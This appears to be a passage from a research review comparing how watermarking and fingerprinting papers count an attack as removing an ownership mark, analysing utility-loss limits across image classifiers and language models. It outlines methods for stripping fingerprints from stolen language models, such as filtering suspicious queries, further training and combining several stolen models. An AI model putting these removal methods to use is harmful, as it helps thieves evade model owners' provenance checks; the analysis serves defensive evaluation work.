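The new scheme is the only one of the five that resists forgery. It is only slightly better at resisting removal. On CIFAR-10 it withstands one more attack than Adi's scheme or Noise, and on CIFAR-100 all three fail only against transfer learning.

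Transfer learning defeats every scheme on both datasets. The paper acknowledges this and says that no existing watermark withstands transfer learning and knowledge distillation (another way of training a copy on a model's outputs).

Transfer learning only narrowly defeated ChainMarks, and the result depended on the decision threshold. After the attack, an unrelated model would have had a 1.2% chance of matching the watermark as well as the stolen model did on CIFAR-10, and a 3.5% chance on CIFAR-100. The paper's limit is 1%, so the watermark counted as removed. Under the 5% limit used in the 2021 study, it would have counted as present, and ChainMarks would have withstood all 16 removal attacks.

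For the other 15 attacks, the corresponding probability was 0.6% or lower. The watermark was therefore readable every time, so none of these attacks would count as a successful removal, however loose the limit on accuracy.

The same can't be said of the Content scheme. Six of the 17 attacks defeated it on CIFAR-10, counting the ambiguity attack, and each must have left the model with at least 81.9% accuracy to qualify. Yet the mean accuracy over all the attacks was 56%. If the mean gives each attack equal weight, the other eleven averaged no more than 42%, and at least six of them must have missed the accuracy requirement. The table of verdicts marks the scheme as "robust" against all eleven, but the attacks that missed the requirement would have received that verdict even if they had removed the watermark.

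### What the averages hide

*ChainMarks* concludes more broadly from its mean accuracies that a thief can't weaken the watermark much without seriously damaging the model. The CIFAR-10 figures seem to support this. Mean accuracy for the new scheme fell to 78%, about 85% of the source model's accuracy. That is below the paper's own limit, so an attack that did this much damage would fail on utility alone.

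On CIFAR-100 the conclusion doesn't hold. Mean watermark accuracy fell from 100% to 34%, compared with 67% on CIFAR-10, while test accuracy barely changed, from 68.3% to 68%. The watermark still passed the ownership test because an unmarked model with a hundred classes rarely matches the watermark labels by chance. For the Noise scheme, the average attacked model was five points more accurate than the source model, presumably because some attacks include extra training on good data.

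Even on CIFAR-10, a mean of 78% is a poor guide to a typical attack, and a thief would choose the best attack rather than an average one. Suppose that 14 of the 17 attacks leave 90% accuracy and the other three leave 22%. The mean is (14 × 90 + 3 × 22) / 17 = 78%, and most attacks would meet the utility limit comfortably. The mean would also be 78% if every attack left exactly 78%, but then none would meet the limit. The paper gives no accuracy for individual attacks, so readers can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

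### Whom a loose limit favours

Raising the permitted accuracy loss can only add to the list of successful removals, because every surrogate that met the stricter limit still qualifies. A looser limit therefore makes it easier to claim that an attack works and harder to claim that a watermark is robust. The 90% rule helps *Neural Dehydration*, which presents an attack, and sets a harder test for *ChainMarks*, which presents a defence, even though both papers apply it to the same kind of model and partly to the same watermarks.

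An attack paper is therefore more cautious if it sets a strict limit on accuracy loss, and a defence paper if it sets a loose one. A reader who thinks 90% is the wrong figure can still use many of the results. An attack that lowers accuracy by one point succeeds under any limit of one point or more, which covers the least damaging of the removals on CIFAR-10. A watermark that is still readable after an attack has survived it under any limit, which covers 15 of the 16 removal attacks on ChainMarks. Results don't carry over to a different limit if the verdict depended on accuracy, as it did when Adi's watermark was removed with a loss of 7.9 points, or when Content was judged robust because the surrogate had lost too much accuracy.

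A defence paper gets credit for a loose limit only if its attacks use it. If an evaluator runs an attack at a mild setting and the model loses only one point, a nine-point limit has not made the test harder.

### Later defences against the same attack

This matters for *SEW*, which tests a new watermark against the attack from *Neural Dehydration*. Mi Zhang and Min Yang worked on both papers. The new watermark is based on the idea that the attack doesn't need the owner's exact trigger, because a network usually responds to many similar patterns too. The owner therefore also trains the network on slightly altered triggers with their correct labels, so that it learns to respond only to the exact one.

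The defence worked well against the attack as the researchers ran it. Without the extra training, the attack cut watermark accuracy on CIFAR-10 to under 3%. With it, the results were as follows:

| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Watermark accuracy after | Loss a 90% rule would allow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.8% | 92.2% | 99% | 9.3 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.3% | 74.3% | 91% | 7.5 points |
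| TinyImageNet | 53.6% | 52.3% | 99% | 5.4 points |

*SEW* sets no numerical utility limit and refers only to "unacceptable degradation". A limit wouldn't change the verdict on these three results, because the watermark is almost intact. But the last column shows how much more accuracy a thief could have given up. The researchers ran the attacks with the default settings in the published code, so the results don't establish whether a harsher version would have succeeded within that allowance.

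The attack may have been milder in the retest than in the original paper. In the original CIFAR-10 test, removing exponential weighting lowered the model's accuracy by 4.7 points. In the retest, the attack lowered it by only about one point, and the watermark kept 89% of its accuracy. The retest also used VGG16 instead of ResNet-18, so the two results aren't directly comparable. The results for Adi's scheme suggest the opposite. In the retest, the attack cut its watermark accuracy to about 15% while lowering model accuracy by only 0.1 points, compared with 7.9 points for a similar result in the original paper. The loss of model accuracy evidently depends a good deal on the network and the implementation.

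Karim, Feigl and colleagues (2026) report a much larger loss of accuracy in *Steal the Knowledge, Inherit the Mark*. They designed two watermarks meant to pass from a model to copies trained on its outputs. One is in the class scores and the other is in the features, the internal description of a picture that some services also return. They ran the basic version of the same attack on copies trained for CIFAR-100. Accuracy fell by about 18 points, but both watermarks remained detectable in all ten copies that should carry them.

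Karim and colleagues also attacked copies of unmarked models, and those lost about 18 points too. These copies had no watermark to remove, so the loss came from the attack itself, which, as they ran it, damaged every model. *ChainMarks* reports no such control, so the fall in its CIFAR-10 average may have little to do with the watermark.

Four other attacks in the same study removed the watermark in the class scores but lowered accuracy by 12 to 19 points. Under the 90% rule all four would count as failures, since the copies started at 59% accuracy and none ended above 48%. Karim and colleagues set no limit on lost accuracy and report that these attacks can erase the watermark, though the 90% rule would have let them call it robust. They also note that the loss doesn't show that removing the watermark has to reduce accuracy this much, because the unmarked copies lost just as much.

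## Copies trained on a classifier's answers: which model is the loss measured against?

A thief who trains a copy on a classifier's answers usually ends up with a weaker model, even without trying to remove the watermark. In *DAWN*, Szyller, Marchal and colleagues (2019) copied a CIFAR-10 classifier with 94.66% accuracy. Their copy kept the whole watermark but reached only 88.41% accuracy, so its loss relative to the source model was already over the five-point limit.

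The copy then lost another 3.6 points when the watermark was removed. That loss is within a five-point limit if it is measured from the copy, but the total loss from the source model is 9.8 points, which exceeds the limit. An evaluator could also compare the final model with one the thief could have trained without stealing anything, which gives a different result.

### Copying a copy

DAWN, one of the eleven schemes in the 2021 test, puts the watermark in a service's answers rather than in the model. The service deliberately gives wrong answers to fewer than 0.5% of each customer's queries, and a secret key determines which ones. A thief who trains a copy on the answers also trains it to repeat the mistakes. In the extraction tests, the owner can claim any model that repeats more than half of these mistakes.

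Szyller and colleagues require that nobody can remove the mark without making the copy "unusable". They express this as an accuracy far below the source model's (≪) but give no number. Adi and colleagues had earlier used ≈, also without a number.

One way to attack the scheme is to copy the copy. The thief controls the first copy, so nobody inserts deliberate mistakes into its answers, and new queries are unlikely to bring out the mistakes it has already learned. Szyller and colleagues tried this on six classifiers. For three small networks, the thief had a few real pictures and generated the other queries. For three larger ones, the thief sent 100,000 ImageNet photographs in each round and started from a network already trained on ImageNet. The table gives test accuracy in per cent and losses in percentage points.

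| Classifier | Source model | First copy | Second copy | Loss from source model | Loss from first copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, small network | 98.70 | 71.10 | 49.06 | 49.6 | 22.0 |
| Traffic signs, small network | 91.50 | 50.66 | 29.51 | 62.0 | 21.2 |
| CIFAR-10, small network | 84.50 | 45.70 | 37.80 | 46.7 | 7.9 |
| Traffic signs, large network | 98.42 | 97.72 | 97.30 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
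| CIFAR-10, large network | 94.66 | 88.41 | 84.85 | 9.8 | 3.6 |
| Caltech objects in 256 classes, large network | 74.62 | 71.98 | 70.95 | 3.7 | 1.0 |

The watermark was gone from all six second copies, which repeated only 3% to 18% of the mistakes. Szyller and colleagues rejected the three small networks as too inaccurate to be useful, since each had less than half the accuracy of its source model. They counted the three large ones as still useful, including the one that had lost 9.8 points. In a variant where the thief kept training the first copy instead of starting again, they rejected a model that had lost 35 points. Their unstated limit must therefore lie between 9.8 and 35 points.

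The DAWN paper's conclusions don't quite agree with each other. It concedes that DAWN can't protect a model from a thief with unlimited natural pictures. But its closing list of requirements says that copying twice makes the model unusable, and counts the watermark as unremovable.

### Three verdicts on one model

For the large CIFAR-10 network, whether the second copy passes depends on which model it is compared with. Compared with the source model, it fails the five-point limit and narrowly fails the 90% rule, which would require 85.19% accuracy. It passes both when compared with the first copy, because it has kept 96% of that copy's accuracy.

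The second copy looks like a great success compared with what the thief could have trained alone. The thief had photographs from ImageNet and, unless somebody had labelled them with the ten CIFAR-10 classes, needed the service's answers to train a CIFAR-10 classifier. The second copy gets 85% right, compared with 10% for guessing.

For the small CIFAR-10 network, the same comparison makes the attack look pointless. The thief used about 10,000 real CIFAR-10 pictures over the two rounds and got a model with 37.8% accuracy. In the *Neural Dehydration* experiments, a thief with only 1,000 of these pictures trained a new model that reached 45% to 49% accuracy. The networks differ, but a thief who knew the classes of the 10,000 pictures would very probably have done better by training on them directly.

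That network also shows the weakness of measuring from the first copy. The second copy scores 7.9 points below the first, which would pass a ten-point limit, but only because the first copy was so poor. The thief had divided the real pictures between the two rounds, which made the first copy poorer than it had to be. When Szyller and colleagues used all the pictures in a single round, the copy reached 61%, which is 23 points above the second copy.

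Accuracy lost relative to the first copy is the damage done by removing the watermark. Measuring the loss against the source model instead shows how much of the owner's product the thief failed to capture, which matters to the owner. But a thief who could only send queries never had the source model, so they don't give up its accuracy. Whether the theft was worthwhile depends on the model the thief could have had without it.

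### When the copying fails before the watermark does

If the thief already has the weights and uses extraction only to remove the watermark, however, the source model is the natural comparison, because the thief could keep using it. Suyoung Lee and colleagues studied this case in *Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks*. They excluded every surrogate whose test accuracy had fallen by more than 5%, on the grounds that it couldn't support a working service.

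Lee and colleagues marked classifiers for five datasets with eleven schemes, which gave them 55 source models. The thief had half of the test pictures, plus pictures from another collection that the source model labelled. They didn't settle on a single decision threshold. Extraction defeated the watermarks in 26 of the 55 models if the owner must recover 80% of the triggers, and in 16 if 10% is enough.

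On CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, the copies lost so much accuracy that Lee and colleagues judged extraction ineffective, even though the watermarks had mostly disappeared. Of the 22 copies for these two datasets, 15 recognised fewer than 10% of the triggers, and none recognised more than 65%.

The thief's supply of pictures probably explains much of this. With half of each CIFAR test set, the thief had 500 pictures per class for CIFAR-10 but only 50 for CIFAR-100. For TinyImageNet, the thief had 25 per class. In the *ChainMarks* tests, the thief had the whole training set, and transfer learning defeated all five schemes on CIFAR-100. Lee and colleagues point out that models with many classes tend to lose more accuracy under attack, and recommend testing on more datasets. Judging by their figures, evaluators should also vary the number of pictures per class, because otherwise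 a shortage of data can be mistaken for a strong watermark.

### Tying the watermark to ordinary features

Extraction often loses a watermark because the network processes trigger images separately from ordinary ones. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *DeepTracer* that abstract trigger images activated different neurons than ordinary images did. A thief's queries resemble ordinary images, so a copy trained on the answers learns little about the triggers.

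Jia and colleagues designed their entangled watermark to prevent this separation. During training, an extra loss term pulls the network's internal representations of the trigger images towards those of ordinary images. The same neurons then have to process both, so a copy that learns the ordinary task should also learn the watermark, and an attack that destroys the watermark should damage the ordinary task.

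*Class-feature Watermark* measures the entanglement at each layer of the network. The researchers average the layer's representations of the trigger images, do the same for ordinary images, and take the absolute value of the cosine similarity between the two averages. A value of 1 means the averages lie along the same line, and 0 means they are at right angles. The score is the lowest value in any layer, since one layer that separates the two tasks is enough to break the link. When the score fell below about 0.3, ordinary trigger watermarks largely failed to pass to copies.

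Later studies disagree about how entanglement affects the accuracy of the owner's model. On CIFAR-10, *Class-feature Watermark* reports that the marked model was 1.6 points less accurate than an unmarked one. Yang and colleagues found it 4.1 points less accurate, while Lee and colleagues found it 3.1 points more accurate. On CIFAR-100, Yang and colleagues found a gain of 7.4 points and Lee and colleagues a gain of 6.3. A watermark is unlikely to improve a classifier that much, so the marked and unmarked models presumably differed in their training as well. An evaluator who measures loss from an unmarked model therefore has to train it as carefully as the marked one, because these differences are as large as the utility limits.

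Embedding the watermark didn't always work, either. On CIFAR-10, the marked source model itself recognised 99.9% of the triggers in *Class-feature Watermark*, but only 19% in the tests by Yang and colleagues and 16% in those by Lee and colleagues. The mark was so weak in the latter two that attacking it reveals little about entanglement.

### The attack on entangled watermarks

*Class-feature Watermark* also presents a removal attack for entangled watermarks. The attack targets the boundary between ordinary pictures and their altered, relabelled versions. The thief has the weights of the source model or of a copy and, for CIFAR-10, 5% of the training pictures. On CIFAR-10 source models, the attack lowered the watermark success rates of four existing schemes by at least 88.79 points, and no model lost more than 1.15 points of accuracy.

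The researchers state a utility loss limit of 2%, "where applicable", for all the removal methods they compare. They don't explain the figure, and they apply it to whichever model is under attack. One pruning method exceeded it, reducing the accuracy of a copy with the entangled watermark from 89% to 68% without removing the watermark. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the new attack also exceeded the limit very slightly against two schemes.

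When the thief first copies the source model and then attacks the copy, the loss can again be measured against several models. The table gives CIFAR-10 results for three schemes. MEA-Defender builds its trigger pictures from two ordinary classes, and Blend mixes a pattern into ordinary pictures. The unmarked model has 93.55% accuracy.

| Scheme | Source model | Copy | Copy after removal | Loss from copy | Loss from source model | Loss from unmarked model |
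|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entangled | 91.98 | 89.15 | 88.51 | 0.6 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| MEA-Defender | 85.93 | 82.15 | 81.35 | 0.8 | 4.6 | 12.2 |
| Blend | 93.55 | 89.97 | 88.75 | 1.2 | 4.8 | 4.8 |

The attack left each watermark with a success rate below 6%. If we measure the loss from the copy, all three removals meet the 2% limit. If we measure it from the source model, none does, though all three would meet a five-point limit. If we measure it from the unmarked model, only the removal of Blend meets a five-point limit, and the removal of the entangled watermark misses it by 0.04 points.

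These results count against the idea that losing an entangled watermark must be expensive. In the copy, its success rate fell from 99.7% to 5.9% at a cost of 0.6 points. The new attack wasn't strictly necessary for this. An older method that makes a network forget features unrelated to its task brought the rate down to 10.2% at about the same cost, and an unmarked model scores 17.5% on the same test. The older methods generally did worse on source models, which may be why the paper describes them as failing against entangled watermarks. (The 2021 test found a higher price on ImageNet, about three points.)

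In a fourth scheme in the comparison, the watermark itself damaged the source model. The scheme was incompatible with data augmentation, the usual practice of training on slightly altered versions of each picture, and the marked model reached only 73.8% accuracy. The removal attack restored augmentation and raised accuracy to 82.5%, almost nine points above the source model. That was still 11 points below the unmarked model, so a thief who could train the unmarked model would have no use for the stolen copy.

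*Class-feature Watermark* introduces a watermark that uses unaltered pictures. The owner takes pictures from several classes unrelated to the model's task and trains the model to treat them as one class. This lowered accuracy by 0.3 points on CIFAR-10 and by 2.7 on ImageNette. The ownership check tests whether the pictures cluster, either under their assigned label or under one other predictable label.

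The paper reports a success rate of at least 70.15% after both extraction and the removal attack, although its table includes one result of 64.67%. That result comes from CIFAR-20, a version of CIFAR-100 with 20 broad classes. The copy had 72.2% accuracy, compared with 81.3% for the source model, so it would have failed the 90% rule even if the watermark had vanished. In the other nine tests, the final copy met the rule by keeping at least 90% of the source model's accuracy, and the watermark was still readable.

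### Readable watermarks in useless copies

Yang and colleagues make greater use of ordinary pictures. Each of their triggers is a collage of four pictures from four different classes, shrunk to fit, and the owner trains the model to give it a label that an unmarked model would almost never choose. Another training term pulls pictures with the same label closer together. Embedding the mark changed accuracy by −0.06 points on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), +0.28 on CIFAR-10 and −0.95 on CIFAR-100. The owner can claim a model as theirs if it gives the assigned label to more than 20% of the triggers.

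Yang and colleagues refer to an "acceptable range" of accuracy loss without giving a number. This matters in their extraction tests because many of the copies barely work. The next table gives results for their own watermark in copies made by two attacks. One queries the source model with a large pool of natural pictures, and the other uses only pictures it generates. In both, the thief sees only the predicted label.

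| Dataset | Source model's accuracy | Attack | Copy's accuracy | Triggers recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.59% | Natural pictures | 67.01% | 74.70% |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.59% | No real pictures | 16.69% | 97.15% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50.72% | Natural pictures | 34.18% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50.72% | No real pictures | 5.18% | 75.60% |

Finding the watermark in a copy with 17% accuracy doesn't weaken the claim that the scheme is robust, but it is of little use to the owner, since nobody would want the copy. The problem is more serious for the rival schemes, because the attack without real pictures produced no CIFAR-100 copy above 9% accuracy for any scheme, yet the comparison still counts a missing watermark in those copies as a weakness. The thief would have failed in all these cases under any of the utility limits described so far.

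The tests in which the copies still work are more informative. Yang and colleagues copied a CIFAR-10 source model with 85.71% accuracy and then copied the copy, as Szyller and colleagues had done. With the same attack and the same type of network in both rounds, the first copy reached 81.37% and the second 81.05%, and the second still recognised every trigger. In three harder combinations, the second copy recognised between 89% and 99%. One of these second copies was 1.6 points more accurate than the first because the thief had switched to a different network. Its loss measured against the first copy was therefore negative, which again makes the first copy an unreliable comparison.

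### A thief with no need to steal

A thief with enough labelled pictures can train a classifier directly, and that classifier will have no watermark to remove. Let S be the accuracy of the surrogate after the attack and H the accuracy of the best model the thief could train without stealing. The theft then gains the thief S − H in accuracy. If the thief has the full labelled training set and uses the same type of network, H is about the accuracy of an unmarked model. S can hardly be higher than that, so the gain is roughly zero or negative.

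In Yang and colleagues' experiments, a thief who queried their CIFAR-10 model with CIFAR-10 pictures got a copy that reached 83.5% accuracy and recognised 83% of the triggers. An unmarked model trained on the dataset's own labels reached 85.3%. A thief who had those labels could therefore have got a more accurate model, without the watermark, by training on them instead of stealing.

In the robustness tests in *DAWN*, the measured loss also depends on which model is used for comparison. Szyller and colleagues gave the thief the whole training set and assumed that the service answered every query correctly, apart from 250 deliberate mistakes. On CIFAR-10, the thief's small network repeated 92% of these mistakes. Standard methods against memorisation reduced that to 25%, and the network's accuracy was then 77%. This is two points below the 79% of an equally small network trained without those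 methods. But the same network trained on correct labels reaches 84.6%, so a thief who already had the labels would lose more than seven points.

The argument doesn't apply to a thief who has plenty of pictures but no labels, like the one in the extraction tests by Lukas and colleagues. This is realistic for everyday photographs, which anyone can collect, but Szyller and colleagues give medical images as a case where privacy makes even unlabelled pictures hard to get.

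Lee and colleagues say that people may also steal models because they lack computing power, and that training ResNet-50 on ImageNet can take several weeks on one older graphics processor. Lukas and colleagues calculated a much lower cost, so a lack of computing power is a weak motive for stealing classifiers of that size. It is a much stronger motive for copying a language model through its answers.

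When an experiment gives the thief the full training set, a watermark that is still readable afterwards is strong evidence for the defence, because a real thief would probably have less to work with. Removing the watermark with little loss of accuracy is weaker evidence of a practical threat. The training data, rather than the stolen model, may explain why accuracy stayed high, and a thief with the labels could have trained an equally good model without the risk of being caught.

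An evaluator can check whether the surrogate is worth stealing by training another model on only the pictures and labels the thief has, with nothing from the source model. If that model is as accurate as the surrogate, the removal has gained the thief nothing, even if the surrogate's accuracy is within a point of the source model's. If it is much less accurate, as it would be for a thief with 100,000 unlabelled photographs, a surrogate ten points less accurate than the source model may still be well worth stealing.

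## Language-model fingerprints judged by average benchmark score

Language models have many abilities, such as answering questions, following instructions and solving mathematical problems, and an attack can damage one more than the others. Researchers usually test several abilities and average the scores.

In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, published in September 2025, Anshul Nasery and colleagues use an average benchmark score to judge attacks on ten fingerprinting schemes. They consider two kinds of misuse. Someone may release a modified open-weight model without crediting its makers, as happened in 2024 with Llama3-V, which its developers later withdrew. A private model may also leak, as happened the same year when an anonymous user posted one online as miqu-1-70b.

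### A thief with no equally good model

The thief in this study has the fingerprinted model's weights and uses the model to run a public service, while the owner can only send queries. The thief knows how the fingerprinting scheme works but not the owner's secret choices. In each attack, the thief alters some of the model's answers or filters out suspicious queries, which can make the service worse for ordinary users.

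Nasery and colleagues also assume that the thief can't run another model of the same quality. Without this assumption, the thief could use a second model to reword every answer. They set this attack aside because needing such a model "defeats the purpose of stealing the fingerprinted model in the first place".

The assumption takes into account the thief's next-best alternative, which most of the classifier studies left out. It holds that the stolen model is better than anything else the thief could run, but it doesn't specify by how much, and that gap determines how much loss the thief can accept. If the best alternative scores 90% as well as the stolen model, the thief is still better off with the stolen model after an attack that lowers its score by 5%, but not after one that lowers it by 12%. If the alternative scores only 60% as well, the thief could accept either loss.

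The argument against rewording is weaker if the second model is only slightly worse than the stolen one. The second model may be able to reword an answer it couldn't have produced, although the rewording might lower the quality of the text.

The experiments use models from the Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 families to stand in for a model with no free equivalent. These models don't fit that assumption, because anyone may download them. A thief with a stolen Qwen model could run a Llama model of about the same size instead.

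### Attack success plotted against utility

Nasery and colleagues tested each scheme with 16 or 128 fingerprints. The test models have roughly one billion or eight billion parameters, and their makers had trained them to follow users' requests. Nasery and colleagues measured attack success as the share of fingerprint queries that no longer identify the model.

Four benchmarks measure utility. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions, GSM8K consists of mathematical word problems, GPQA-Diamond has difficult science questions, and TriviaQA has questions with short factual answers. Relative utility is the mean accuracy under attack divided by the mean accuracy before the attack.

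The paper sets no limit on utility loss. It plots relative utility against attack success for a range of attack settings, so readers can look up the success rate at whatever loss they think a thief would accept, such as 3% or 10%. This is more informative than a verdict at one fixed limit. However, the headline table lists only success rates, and its caption describes the loss in utility as "minimal".

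### Strict and lenient ownership checks

In the headline table, the attacks succeed every time against eight of the ten schemes. They succeed 94% of the time against EditMF, which teaches the model facts about invented novels, and 65% of the time against domain-specific watermarks, which bias the model's choice of words on one subject. The results in the detailed case studies favor the attacks less because they also include an owner who checks the answers more leniently.

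Suppose the secret response to one of the owner's queries is the word "Paris". A strict check accepts an answer only if it begins with "Paris", while a lenient one also accepts "The capital of France is Paris". If the secret response is a whole sentence, the owner can look for one keyword or for a large overlap in wording. A lenient check forces the thief to use a stronger attack, which tends to lower the model's utility more, but an unmarked model is also more likely to match by chance.

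The table compares the headline figures with the most lenient check in each case study. The last column gives the loss of relative utility under that check, or under the sole check if the case study had only one.

| Scheme | Success, headline table | Success, most lenient check | Loss of relative utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprinting | 100% | 100% | under 5% |
| Chain & Hash | 100% | 95% | under 6% |
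| Perinucleus | 100% | 100% | under 5% |
| Implicit Fingerprints | 100% | 100% | under 10% |
| FPEdit | 100% | about 90% | up to 10% |
| EditMF | 94% | about 95% (Qwen), 70% (Llama) | very small |
| ProFLingo | 100% | only one check | very small |
| RoFL | 100% | only one check | very small |
| MergePrint | 100% | only one check | very small |
| Domain-specific watermarks | 65% | only one check | about 8% |

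The headline figures evidently come from different checks. In the lenient check, the owner asks the same question in four wordings and needs only one correct answer. The 100% for FPEdit must come from the strict check, since the figure under the lenient check is about 90%, even when the thief gives up as much as a tenth of the model's utility. The 94% for EditMF matches the lenient check on Qwen; the result on Llama is much lower. With a single wording, the attack on EditMF succeeds every time.

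The secret queries in ProFLingo, RoFL and MergePrint look like gibberish, so a thief can refuse to answer them without affecting many real users. The choice of utility limit therefore hardly matters for these three schemes.

### A few surviving fingerprints may be enough

An owner can identify a model without every fingerprint query succeeding, so an attack success rate of 90% may not be enough for removal. FPEdit's case study used 16 fingerprints, so one or two would still work after such an attack. Chain & Hash used 128, so a 95% success rate would leave about six.

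Whether six matches in 128 queries are enough to identify the model depends on the decision threshold. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Ownership*, compared several fingerprinting schemes and set a threshold for each. They required one match in eight queries for Instructional Fingerprinting and two in ten for Chain & Hash. A test with 128 queries would need a different threshold, because more queries give more opportunities for a chance match. But if chance matches are rare enough, six could still identify the model, and the removal would then fail under any utility limit.

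The domain-specific watermark probably survives for this reason. Nasery and colleagues tested 100 health questions and counted an answer as watermarked if unmarked text would appear as heavily marked less than 1% of the time. After the attack, about 35 answers still met this standard, compared with about one expected from an unmarked model. Nasery and colleagues note that the owner could combine evidence from several queries, and they consider this scheme more secure than those that rely on memorised responses.

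*LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025), which presents this scheme under a later title, reports that the watermark survived every scenario tested, including pruning, further training and paraphrasing. Sun and colleagues found it less reliable. In their version, trained on mathematics questions, the check failed on a Llama model when they only lowered the sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are. This would count as successful removal under almost any utility limit, since changing the temperature should barely reduce the model's usefulness to the thief.

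### What an average can hide

Averaging the four benchmark scores before dividing gives more weight to the tests on which the model already does well. In an invented example, a model scores 80, 80, 30 and 60 on four tests. The table shows its scores after each of three attacks.

| Attack | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Mean | Relative utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 80 | 30 | 60 | 62.5 | 100% |
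| Halves test 3 | 80 | 80 | 15 | 60 | 58.75 | 94% |
| Halves test 1 | 40 | 80 | 30 | 60 | 52.5 | 84% |
| Lowers every score by 6% | 75.2 | 75.2 | 28.2 | 56.4 | 58.75 | 94% |

Halving the third score lowers the average by only 6%, but halving the first lowers it by 16%. The first and third attacks give the same relative utility, although one makes the model slightly worse at everything and the other halves its score on one test. How much that difference matters depends on what the thief wants the model for, as with the lost classes in the 2021 test.

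An evaluator could instead divide each score by its own starting value and then average the four ratios. Halving the score on any one test would then lower the average by 12.5%. With a limit of 90%, the attack that halves the test 3 score would pass under the first method and fail under the second.

Guessing makes the problem worse for tests with low scores. GPQA-Diamond questions have four options, so random guessing gets about 25% right. If the third test were like this, a fall from 30 to 25 would leave the model no better than guessing on that test but lower the overall average by only 2%.

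Nasery and colleagues reduce the problem by also plotting the four benchmarks separately for two Llama models. TriviaQA was the most sensitive to stronger attacks because it expects short factual answers. The larger model's performance fell less than the smaller one's, which suggests that attacks may do less damage to larger models. However, comparing models with one billion and eight billion parameters gives only weak evidence about much bigger ones.

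### Which models the measurements cover

The utility figures come from attacks on the same models without fingerprints. This separates the damage from the attack from any damage caused by fingerprinting, much as the unmarked copies did in the tests by Karim and colleagues. But the thief's users get answers from the fingerprinted model, so any loss from fingerprinting adds to the loss from the attack.

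An attack may also reduce a fingerprinted model's usefulness by a different amount than the base model's, because some fingerprints affect ordinary answers too. When Nasery and colleagues prompted a model carrying the domain-specific watermark with common English words unrelated to its secret subject, about 35% of the responses still carried a detectable signal. An attack that suppresses the signal therefore also changes answers to prompts other than the owner's queries, and testing the attack on the base model can't show how its effects combine with the fingerprint's.

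The study mainly covers chat models and leaves out models that use tools or reason at length before they answer. One wrong word can make a tool command fail, and errors can compound over a long task. A 5% loss on four sets of questions may therefore not mean a 5% loss for someone who uses the model as an agent.

### A 90% limit for language models

*MEraser* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of fingerprint removal, does require the surrogate to keep more than 90% of its baseline accuracy. It also requires the attack to use less than 10% of the resources of the original training. The attack, which removes fingerprints by further training, reduced the fingerprint success rate from 100% to zero for three schemes on three models of about seven billion parameters.

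However, the main results use perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. A perplexity of 5 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely continuations. The paper gives no way to convert a rise in perplexity into a loss of accuracy, so the 90% limit is hard to apply.

In six of the nine cases, perplexity was lower after the attack than it had been in the fingerprinted model. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, since the fingerprinting had made the models worse and the further training partly repaired them.

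In the other three cases, all involving Instructional Fingerprinting, perplexity rose from 4.80 to 7.31 on Llama-2, from 4.09 to 6.87 on Mistral and from 4.26 to 9.10 on AmberChat. The AmberChat value more than doubled, so Zhang and colleagues' description of the final values as close to the originals is hard to accept. The size of the rise on Llama-2 is also uncertain, because another table in the paper lists an increase from only 4.62 to 4.72 for what appears to be the same scheme and model.

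They also tested accuracy and report only slight losses on SciQ, a set of science questions, and SuperGLUE, a group of language-understanding tests. An appendix gives exact scores for five further tests on Mistral, where the attack had removed a fingerprint called UTF. These include ANLI, in which the model must decide whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it or does neither; OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions; and LAMBADA, in which the model must predict the last word of a passage.

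| Test | Before (%) | After (%) | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI, round 1 | 48.1 | 40.3 | 84% |
| ANLI, round 2 | 43.3 | 41.6 | 96% |
| ANLI, round 3 | 44.8 | 39.7 | 89% |
| OpenBookQA | 46.8 | 42.4 | 91% |
| LAMBADA | 69.5 | 63.4 | 91% |
| Mean | 50.5 | 45.5 | 90.1% |

The mean score just meets the 90% limit, but the scores on two of the five tests don't. Zhang and colleagues don't specify whether the limit applies to the average or to each test, so the same attack could count as a success or a failure.

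The result on the first round of ANLI looks even worse after allowing for guessing, which gets about 33% right because there are three possible answers. The fingerprinted model scored about 15 points above that and the surrogate only 7, so the attack removed more than half of the model's advantage over guessing.

More repair doesn't necessarily raise the weakest score. When Zhang and colleagues increased the clean training data from 600 examples to 1,000, scores on OpenBookQA and the other two rounds of ANLI rose by one or two points, but the score on the first round fell by another point, to 39.3%. An evaluator who looked only at the average of these four scores would see a small improvement.

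### A thief with several stolen models

*Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (Fu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter limit, which allows no loss of accuracy. The thief has stolen several comparable models, each with its own fingerprint, and combines their answers. The combined answers must be at least as accurate as those of the best single model.

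In their main tests, Fu and colleagues combined a primary model with two others, all with about seven or eight billion parameters, and measured accuracy on six benchmarks. One of their two methods suppressed every fingerprint for three schemes and was at least as accurate as the best single model in every combination. The other averaged 78% success against Implicit Fingerprints and matched the best model's accuracy in some combinations but not others.

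The paper also plots the accuracy of the primary model alone, which is easier to beat when that model is old, such as Llama-2-7B, and its partners are newer. The best single model is a better comparison because the thief then gets no credit for merely having a stronger model.

This thief doesn't need zero loss, however. The best single model still carries its fingerprint, so a thief who wants to avoid detection can't use it unaltered and might well prefer a combination that is slightly less accurate but untraceable. But the accuracy figures leave out the cost of running three models for every answer, which could matter a great deal to someone selling a service.

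This thief would also violate the main assumption of Nasery and colleagues, which is that no second model of equal quality is available. The two studies therefore measure loss for thieves in different positions, and a small loss for one doesn't imply a small loss for the other.

### Utility in new fingerprinting papers

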